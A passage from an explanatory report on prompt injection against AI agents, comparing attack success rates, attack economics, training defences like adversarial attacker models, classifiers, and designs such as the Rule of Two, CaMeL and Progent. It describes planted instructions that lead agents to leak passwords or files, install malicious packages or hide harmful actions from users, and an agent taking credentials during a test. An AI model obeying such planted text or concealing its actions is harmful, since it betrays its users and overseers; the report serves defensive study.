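Google has published fewer comparable figures. For Gemini 3, it described improvements over its earlier models but gave no success rates, according to VentureBeat. Gemini 4 Carbon seems difficult to attack. The security firm PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one in which any attack on that model has succeeded. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a reason to present its own attacks as unusually strong.

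### How the setting changes the rate

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6 per cent of scenarios within 200 attempts when it operated a screen, but in none when it worked in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that both tests ran without safeguards. An agent that operates a screen can encounter text from almost any source and take almost any action, while a coding agent in a restricted environment encounters text from fewer sources and can take fewer actions.

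Safeguards around the model can help a great deal, at least against few attempts. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, against an internal attacker that combined techniques already known to work:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
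| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With the improved safeguards, the choice of model made little difference. The old safeguards barely helped, so a company can tell very little about how safe an agent is just from knowing that it has safeguards.

Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, they reduced the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. The number of attempts may not be the only reason, because the model and setting also differed from those in the Chrome test.

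Some recent tests have found no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent does, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios would be 2.3 per cent. But they are not a random sample, and future attackers will write new ones.

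A score of zero also depends on the attacker. Opus 4.6 scored zero for coding in February, but by June Anthropic had reported successful attacks on coding agents that used newer models. Digital Applied (2026) gives attack success rates of 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The rates probably rose because the attacks had improved or the scenarios had changed, not because the newer models were worse than Opus 4.6.

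OpenAI also tested agents that came across a message board during a browsing task, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27 per cent. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 per cent does not estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

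### From a success rate to a breach

Attacks with a low success rate can still succeed many times if agents read planted text often enough. If each encounter has a 0.2 per cent chance of success and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 2 per cent over 10 encounters, 18 per cent over 100 and 86 per cent over 1,000. For a single company, the chance is likely to be lower, because its agents do similar work and will tend to resist the same text every time.

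How often agents encounter attacks depends on how common planted text is. Suppose a company's agents read a million outside documents a year. If one in 100,000 contains an attack, they encounter ten attacks a year, and if one in 1,000 does, they encounter a thousand. The higher rate raises the company's risk from slight to very serious, even though the agents are equally resistant in both cases. Benchmarks do not measure how common attacks are, because their designers put an attack in every test.

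The planted text also has to suit the agent that reads it. An instruction to forward an e-mail does nothing if the agent has no access to e-mail. Even an agent that obeys may have no secrets to disclose, or a person may stop the action in time. The expected number of breaches is therefore

documents read × share with planted text × success rate × share of successes that cause real damage.

Only the third factor comes from a benchmark, and even that may not match real conditions. Gray Swan's benchmark contains selected attacks, which are probably stronger than the average attack an agent will meet, and its scenarios give the agent something harmful to do. Both choices raise the success rate. But a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to the agent as a determined attacker would, which lowers the rate.

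So a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts does not mean that one company in 50 will suffer a breach. It is more useful for comparing models that faced the same attacks or checking whether a new version has become weaker.

### What preparation and failure cost

The published costs of preparing an attack are low. Churilov's search for invented package names cost about $1,160, and registering a name is free. Gray Swan's 2025 competition offered $171,800 in prizes and produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 in prizes per attack. Participants gave much of their time for free, so hiring people to do the same work would cost more.

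Resistant models take more work to attack. In Gray Swan's later competition, participants succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.5, or one in 200 on average. Computers can do some of this work. OpenAI built an attacking model that succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for people. OpenAI keeps that model for its own testing, but its results show that skilled human labour need not always limit the number of attacks.

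Evidence is mixed on whether one attack works on many targets. Attacks that break the most resistant models often work on weaker ones, but only 22 per cent of INFUSE's successful attacks worked again in Claude Code or Codex.

When many companies use the same model, its developer can also block a known attack for all of them at once. An attacker who uses the same text everywhere makes the attack easier to discover and may lose every target together. PyPI's removal of Claude's malicious package similarly protected everyone who might have installed it later.

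For the same reason, a failed attempt can still harm the attacker. If an agent ignores an e-mail, the sender loses practically nothing. But the agent may mention the suspicious text to its user, or a monitoring system may report it. OpenAI now monitors for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. An attacker who is detected may lose an account, a web page or a technique that took weeks to develop.

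The tests above don't measure how failed attempts hurt an attacker, because both the competition participants and the automated attackers could fail hundreds of times without consequences. So the success rates after 100 or 200 attempts apply only where an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. That may be easy on public web pages that nobody checks, but much harder in a company that investigates the first suspicious message.

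### What a success is worth

The premise with the weakest support is that a successful attack is worth more than the attacker spends. Cross attributes to IBM an estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Even if that is right, it measures what victims lose to investigations, lawyers and interrupted work, and none of that money goes to the attacker. The average also covers only incidents serious enough to count as breaches, so it can't be multiplied by a benchmark's success rate.

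Demonstrations show what attackers could take, but they aren't evidence that anyone has stolen data or made money this way. Cross gives the example of EchoLeak, a serious flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed planted text to extract data without any action by the user.

News reports sometimes present researchers' tests as real-world attacks. VentureBeat describes, under a heading about real-world attacks, how PromptArmor's researchers stole files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, days after its launch. They put a file with hidden instructions in a folder that the agent could read. The agent then sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own web service, which the sandbox allowed it to contact. The attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, but the report names no victim.

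### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The real cases that Microsoft, Forever Security and Google documented are good evidence that people are trying to influence agents, but they provide little evidence about losses. Microsoft counted only attempts, and Forever Security stopped its customer's agent in time. People had registered only about 1 per cent of the invented package names that Churilov tracked. The clearest loss came from an accident, when Claude took a security company's credentials during a test.

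Many of the figures come from companies that benefit when customers consider the danger serious. Forever Security and PromptArmor sell security for AI agents, as does Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers counted the web addresses that models invent. Gray Swan sells tools for testing models. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite incentive, since a low attack success rate helps them sell their models. These incentives are a reason to look closely at what each group counted, though they don't make the figures wrong.

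Detection counts from security products need particularly careful interpretation. If somebody copies one planted sentence to a thousand pages, a scanner may count a thousand attacks. It may also count researchers' tests, jokes and instructions that no current model would follow. A count can rise because there are more attacks, more customers or a more sensitive scanner. For readers to estimate harm, a security company would have to report how many agents read the text, how many followed it, and what happened next.

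### The sceptical case

A sceptic can argue that actual harm has been much smaller than the demonstrations suggest. Agents have tens of millions of users, and researchers have described attacks on them for more than three years. If exploitation were cheap and profitable, there should be many confirmed victims by now, but the documented cases are mostly attempts, accidents and researchers' tests.

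Low success rates and rare attacks could explain this. About 35 million people used Codex and ChatGPT Work each week in September. Suppose each person's agents read ten outside documents a week, and one document in 100,000 contained an attack. Agents would then encounter 3,500 attacks a week. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, about seven would succeed, and some of those would do no damage. Even at the 3.1 per cent measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, only about 108 would succeed.

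Criminals may also have better options than attacking an agent. They can use stolen passwords or send people fraudulent e-mails without knowing anything about a company's agent or its tools. Even a cheap attack on an agent is less attractive if another method brings in more money for the same effort.

A company might lose more from its agents' ordinary mistakes than from attacks, because agents do ordinary work every day and may seldom meet an attacker. OpenAI gave Astra office tasks that were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With its usual rules about asking for confirmation, Astra still caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of data, in 3.0 per cent of cases. The rate in normal work should be lower.

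Successful attacks can be hard to see, which weakens the sceptical case. An agent may hide the harmful action from its user, as Gray Swan's competition required in most scenarios. A company that discovers stolen data may never learn that a web page caused the theft, or may prefer not to disclose the theft. The small number of confirmed victims is therefore better evidence against widespread destructive attacks, which people would notice, than against quiet theft.

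Few successful attacks in one period also don't mean there will be few in the next. In the calculation above, if planted text were 100 times as common, about 700 attacks a week would succeed instead of seven, even if the agents and the quality of the attacks stayed the same. Attackers have more reason to plant such text as agents gain access to payments, private files and live systems.

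## Training and filtering against prompt injection

If planted text becomes more common, losses will depend heavily on how often agents obey it. Developers try to lower that rate by marking untrusted text in the prompt, training the model to give such text less authority, or using classifiers to screen what the agent reads and does.

### Marking untrusted text

Suppose again that the invoice agent opens a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction for agents to send out passwords. The harness can put labels around the page and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Spotlighting, a more thorough version, marks the text throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. The harness can also repeat the developer's request after the page, so that the model reads it last.

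A company can add these defences quickly, even to a model it cannot retrain. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AutoDojo* and found spotlighting among the less effective, even against an attack not adapted to it.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Whoever trains a model can teach it which instructions to prefer. OpenAI trains its models to respect the ranking of message roles described earlier, which it calls the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training tasks in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher one. In one task, a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, and a user's message tries to extract it. A program checks the reply, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for keeping the PIN secret. A web page reaches the model as tool output, at the bottom of the ranking, so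 the developer's request should override the page's sentence about passwords.

StruQ and SecAlign, two earlier methods, divide the prompt into instructions and data. StruQ separates them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The developer then trains the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs each correct answer with one that obeys the planted instruction, and training makes the correct answer more likely relative to the other.

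A model trained this way may learn what planted instructions usually look like instead of learning whose instructions to follow. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting 48 standard attacks to be less conspicuous, without changing their goals or where they appeared. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, failed against 3 of the original attacks and 10 of the rewritten ones. TSGuard, a separate program that checks an agent's actions, went from 4 failures to 26.

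### Screening inputs and actions

An input classifier estimates how likely a tool result is to contain an attack. If the estimate is above a threshold, the harness can remove the text, warn the model or stop the run. Some classifiers are small separate models. Anthropic uses probes, which are detectors trained on the model's internal activations, and runs them before the model acts on what it has read.

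An action classifier examines the tool call the model proposes. In the example, an input classifier might catch the planted sentence. If it didn't, an action classifier might still block the attempt to send the passwords. Anthropic combines the two in auto mode, Claude Code's automatic permission mode, and argues that an attack must defeat both to succeed.

Some attacks are hard for both layers to catch. For example, a README with an altered package name looks like ordinary documentation, and installing a package is an ordinary action. If each layer missed a tenth of attacks, the share getting past both would therefore probably be higher than the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

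### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Researchers often test a defence against a published list of attacks. The defence can score perfectly by recognising phrases that those attacks happen to share, but a real attacker can reword text that fails. Lists also go out of date, because their attacks target older models and developers have since trained newer ones on similar examples.

GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 Arena competition that Wallace and colleagues reran, although the grading program wrongly counted one as a success. But in a comparison in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, 3.1 per cent of single attempts using attacks from a later competition succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The later attacks came from new scenarios, and the testers had selected ones that worked on several models.

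*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence. The attackers knew exactly how each defence worked and had the model's parameters and plenty of computing power. According to Ma and colleagues, these attacks pushed success rates back above 90 per cent for many of the defences. Few real attackers have such advantages, so this is a worst case. The test is also hard to repeat because people helped write many of the attacks.

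Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences against a more ordinary attacker, one who sees only whether an attack worked. Their program revised each attack over six rounds. They tested two defences that mark or restate text in the prompt, four that filter what the agent reads and four that restrict what it may do. None of the ten involved retraining the agent's underlying model. These are some of the results for agents running GPT-4o-mini:

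| Defence | What it does | Success of the fixed attack | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters inputs | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters inputs | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was clearly misleading, but the filter still cut the success rate of adaptive attacks almost in half, from 52.4 per cent with no defence.

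A defence can also look good because the underlying model already resists the attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3 per cent of the time without a defence, so any defence tested on that model would have seemed excellent. The adaptive results can also understate how often attacks could succeed. Against some weak defences, the adapted attacks did worse than the fixed one, partly because the program had to produce text that differed from the attacks it started with.

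### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may resist only those attacks, so OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to keep producing new ones. In each round of training, software chooses a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an e-mail or part of a web page. GPT-Red tries out attacks on a defending model and submits one. If a check confirms that the attack stays within that place, the defender continues its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Both models learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

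In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against several defenders made its attacks more varied. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

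OpenAI reports in its announcement of this work, *GPT-Red* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues report that the model fails on fewer than 4 per cent of indirect attacks in scenarios copied from the Arena.

Some of their other results were weaker. They kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, along with several whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. On this material, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50 to 89 per cent. Some kinds of direct attack also succeed much more often than the low average failure rate suggests. For attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2 per cent in GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent in GPT-5.6, but the remaining failure rate of 4.1 per cent is still about 80 times the average.

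Anthropic's comparison also shows little effect from GPT-Red, since GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. The comparison does not measure the whole benefit, because GPT-5.5 had already been trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red. But it suggests that the latest round of training helped much more against GPT-Red than against attacks written by people.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, used a similar method on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. It trained an attacker that could plant text several times during one task and adjust it to the agent's responses. The defender scored 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack without completing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeded, even if the defender also completed the task. Refusing everything therefore earned a negative score. Each side also trained against earlier versions of the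 other, so that the defender would not forget how to resist old attacks.

In a final step, the attackers challenged two stronger models. Zhang and colleagues collected 5,760 runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate them. They then tested each version of the defender on 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely |
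|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against a learning attacker | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Also against earlier attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Imitation of safe runs added | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the last step. Co-training also helped, since imitation worked best when the defender had already trained against the attackers and those attackers had helped produce the examples. A rate of 0.2 per cent means two or three successful attacks in 1,187 cases. The attacker in this test did not train against the finished model, and one that did might succeed more often.

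### Why indirect attacks remain harder

The average failure rate OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 75 times as high for indirect attacks as for direct ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tests. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

Still, indirect attacks are probably harder to resist for a more basic reason. In the PIN task, the model has one explicit rule about what to refuse, and the attacker's message contradicts it. An agent reading a web page has no such rule for each sentence. It has to use some of the page to do its job, and it can't determine which parts to use from a ranking of sources.

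Ma and colleagues found evidence for this when they sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside content. Some, such as changing an address to one given in the request, stated the action and every detail. Others, such as paying a bill, stated the action but left details to a file. The most open requests, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, left even the action to outside content. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on the most open requests, compared with 43.3 and 63.9 per cent on the first two kinds.

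Filters did not remove this difference. With the PIGuard filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded on 54.2 per cent of the most open requests and 17.3 per cent of the fully specified ones. An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list can look exactly like a genuine one, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may miss it. Three of the defences that restrict actions, including Progent, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request.

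### The results for Claude's browser agents

Some of the strongest evidence of progress comes from browser agents. Anthropic had professional red-teamers find new attacks for 129 web scenarios after Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly eliminated failures on an older test. Anthropic then ran ten attempts per scenario against each model. In its system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, it reported these results for models that reasoned before acting:

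| Model | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Those in use at its release | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

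For Opus 4.8, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent, counting only attacks that the model saw. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell from 62.8 to 3.9 per cent.

Opus 5 avoided all failures only when auto mode was on, and it failed in 11 scenarios without safeguards. Mythos 5 was much easier to attack without safeguards but also had no failures with auto mode, so the perfect scores were due in large part to the classifiers.

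These scores are weaker evidence than they seem because Anthropic reused attacks that red-teamers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Nobody revised the attacks to get past Opus 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security" and that the reused attacks may miss weaknesses specific to newer models.

Safeguards helped far less when Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, lowering the share of injection attempts that succeeded from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent.

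A later coding test showed how much results can depend on the attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that compared two versions of Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Gray Swan had trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios:

| Model | Old attacker, no probes | New attacker, no probes | Old attacker, with probes | New attacker, with probes |
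|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because another safeguard sent some requests to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 without this rerouting, and the attack success rate against it still rose about 65-fold.

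Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. The rate of 90.93 per cent shows that the earlier rate of 2.68 per cent reflected the limits of the attacker used then as well as the strength of the model, but it is not an estimate of how often Opus 5 would fail in ordinary use.

### False alarms and lost usefulness

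Even an accurate classifier can produce far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read a million outside documents a year and ten contain attacks. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Employees who had to check every alarm would probably stop paying attention, and a harness that deleted every flagged document would lose thousands of useful ones.

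Raising the threshold for flagging an attack reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Opus 4.8. In an earlier coding test with safeguards on, 2.09 per cent of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, up from 0.43 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.8 better balanced resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

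To measure how much the defences reduced agents' usefulness, Ma and colleagues gave the agents ordinary tasks with no attack present. PIGuard and ProtectAI removed text that the agents needed, which cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent. A company would have to weigh that certain daily loss against a possible attack.

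Training seems to interfere less with legitimate work, at least in the developers' own tests. OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the fully trained model completed 80.5 per cent of tasks without an attack, up from 77.9 per cent before training. Neither result shows how often a model will ignore a legitimate instruction in a README or a colleague's bug report, which may look much like an attack.

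Safeguards can also interfere with each other. The safeguard that passes requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 is meant to prevent misuse of Claude for hacking. In the test with the old version of Shade, it passed on 95 per cent of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77 per cent of the requests it passed on and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 may have been easier to handle. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

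### Whether the model can solve the problem

Some observers think training has nearly solved prompt injection. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder suggested in a headline that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. The article noted, however, that OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that a full solution may never come. Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved", but hope that each new model will help train a stronger attacker, which will make the next model more resistant.

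*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, calls the safeguards around the model a "deployment-level patch" and argues that it isn't obvious they close the gap between Opus 4.8 and its more resistant predecessor. The browser results suggest that such a patch can be very effective against known attacks. But it protects only the products that include it, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

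The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. An attack success rate of one in 10,000 might be good enough for an agent that summarises news, but not for one that can empty a bank account. Training can clearly reduce the success rate of known attacks, but the jump from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent is a reason to doubt that the rate will stay low once attackers improve. OpenAI's cycle of training stronger attackers and stronger models may keep the rate down, as long as outsiders do not train better attackers.

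Text with no visible sign of tampering, such as the README with the altered package name, could mislead even a model that perfectly followed its user's intentions.

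## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Even a well-trained model might follow the README with the altered package name, so companies also need to limit the damage an agent can do when it makes a mistake. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. When Willison discussed the test in August 2026, he still wanted to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because a package's documentation can make a malicious installation look like routine setup.

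The main principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. In the PDF example, an agent that cannot reach any passwords cannot send them to an outside address, even if it obeys the planted sentence. Least privilege also makes attacks less profitable. If tighter permissions cut what an attacker earns from each success from $10 to $1, the attacker can afford to spend only a tenth as much on preparation, even if agents obey the attack just as often.

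### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The third ability is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

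Consider an e-mail assistant that summarises new messages, searches old ones for context and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spammer could plant an instruction to collect private messages and forward them. Each way of satisfying the rule removes a different function:

| What the company removes | How the assistant then works | What the user loses | What an attacker might still do |
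|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers | Send instructions from a trusted sender's stolen account |
| Private data | It has no access to the real inbox | Most of the reason for having the assistant | Make it send unwanted messages |
| Free communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft | Automatic replies to new contacts | Distort a summary or a draft |

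Removing an agent's ability to communicate freely usually disrupts the user's work least, but disabling its tools for sending messages isn't enough. Willison points out that any tool that loads an image or opens a web address can send data out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could include images from outside sites, which could leak data when the user opened the message and the images loaded. A rule that allowed mail only to trusted recipients would not have stopped this.

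The Rule of Two applies to a single session, so an agent can change its configuration as it works. It might research a topic on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. Starting a new session is less safe if the agent keeps its notes, because they may contain planted text. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or against users who approve actions without reading them.

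### Separating planning from reading

Some agents have to read strangers' messages and act on them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls the tools but never reads untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the action items in Julia's latest e-mail to a to-do list. The privileged model plans to fetch the e-mail, have the quarantined model extract the items, and add them to the list. If the e-mail contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, the quarantined model has no tool for doing so. Even if it follows the instruction, it can only return the wrong text, which then appears on the to-do list.

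*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of restricting agents. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Text planted by an attacker then cannot add an action, but it can still affect the content of a planned one, such as the wording of an e-mail.

The map-reduce pattern lets less information through. Willison describes the paper's example of an agent that must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant, and the system then sends the relevant files. An instruction planted in a file can change the answer for that file, so a false invoice may reach the accountants, but the instruction cannot send the other invoices elsewhere. The pattern suits sorting and filtering much better than tasks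 such as summarizing, which need more than a yes or no from each file.

### One request through CaMeL

The two-model pattern does not stop an attacker from changing the values that the quarantined model returns. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds checks on where each value came from and where it may go. Willison illustrates it with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

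1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that gets the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address and the document's name from the notes. The interpreter labels both values to show that they came from there.
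4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy examines the proposed action, its inputs and their labels. It then allows or denies the action, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. According to TechSpot, the system can also ask the user to confirm.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to list an outside address as Bob's. The program follows the same steps but uses the wrong address. A policy that allows documents to go only to their permitted readers blocks the message. Without that policy, the two-model pattern would have sent the document to the attacker.

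If the attacker instead substitutes the name of another document Bob is allowed to read, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong document.

### What CaMeL's checks cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on 16 banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, CaMeL is close to the plain two-model pattern. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which always enforces its rules. Each agent attempted every task three times without an attack, and the researchers also ran each task with nine different attacks:

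| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Runs that resisted the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

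The totals for CaMeL are lower because some of its runs did not finish.

Even without the policy checks, CaMeL resisted about 99 per cent of attacks. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. But the attacks came from a standard benchmark, and an attacker who knew the design would probably focus on planting false values instead of commands.

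With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5 per cent of the 16 tasks. The margins of error are wide because the sample is small, though the drop was similar for both models. Ma and colleagues classify 11 of the tasks as ones where the user relies on outside content for details, such as the account number on a bill. A policy that blocks payments to account numbers from untrusted files will block payment of genuine bills as well as forged ones.

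Randori loses fewer tasks because its plan can specify in advance that it will trust certain content, such as a particular bill, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same combination of task and attack. The user asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori would have blocked this attack, but it also could not have made the genuine payment. Endorsement lets the planning model choose which content to trust, but does not verify that the content is genuine.

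*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies how to protect teams of agents with CaMeL, says the loss of usefulness is comparatively modest and should shrink as models get better at writing code. The banking results give reason to doubt this, because GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 attempts with the checks on, which suggests that the policies were the main obstacle. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

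### Progent's permission rules

Progent restricts an agent's actions but doesn't keep untrusted content away from the model that plans them. A second model reads the user's request and writes rules for what the agent may do, and ordinary software checks each tool call against them. If the user asks the agent to pay the December bill, the rules might let it read the bill and make a payment, but not change the account's password. The second model can update the rules as the agent works. This makes Progent more flexible than a fixed plan, but an attacker who could influence the updates might be able to loosen the rules.

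Ma and colleagues tested Progent and CaMeL on 57 banking, messaging and travel tasks. They measured how many tasks the agents completed without an attack and how often adaptive attacks succeeded:

| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, Progent | Completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
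| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Progent lowered the share of completed tasks by 4 to 11 percentage points, and CaMeL lowered it by 25 to 51. CaMeL is a poor trade-off for Claude Haiku 4.5 in this test, because it prevents an attack in about one run in 80 but stops the agent from completing about 42 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise complete. CaMeL could still be worth using if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

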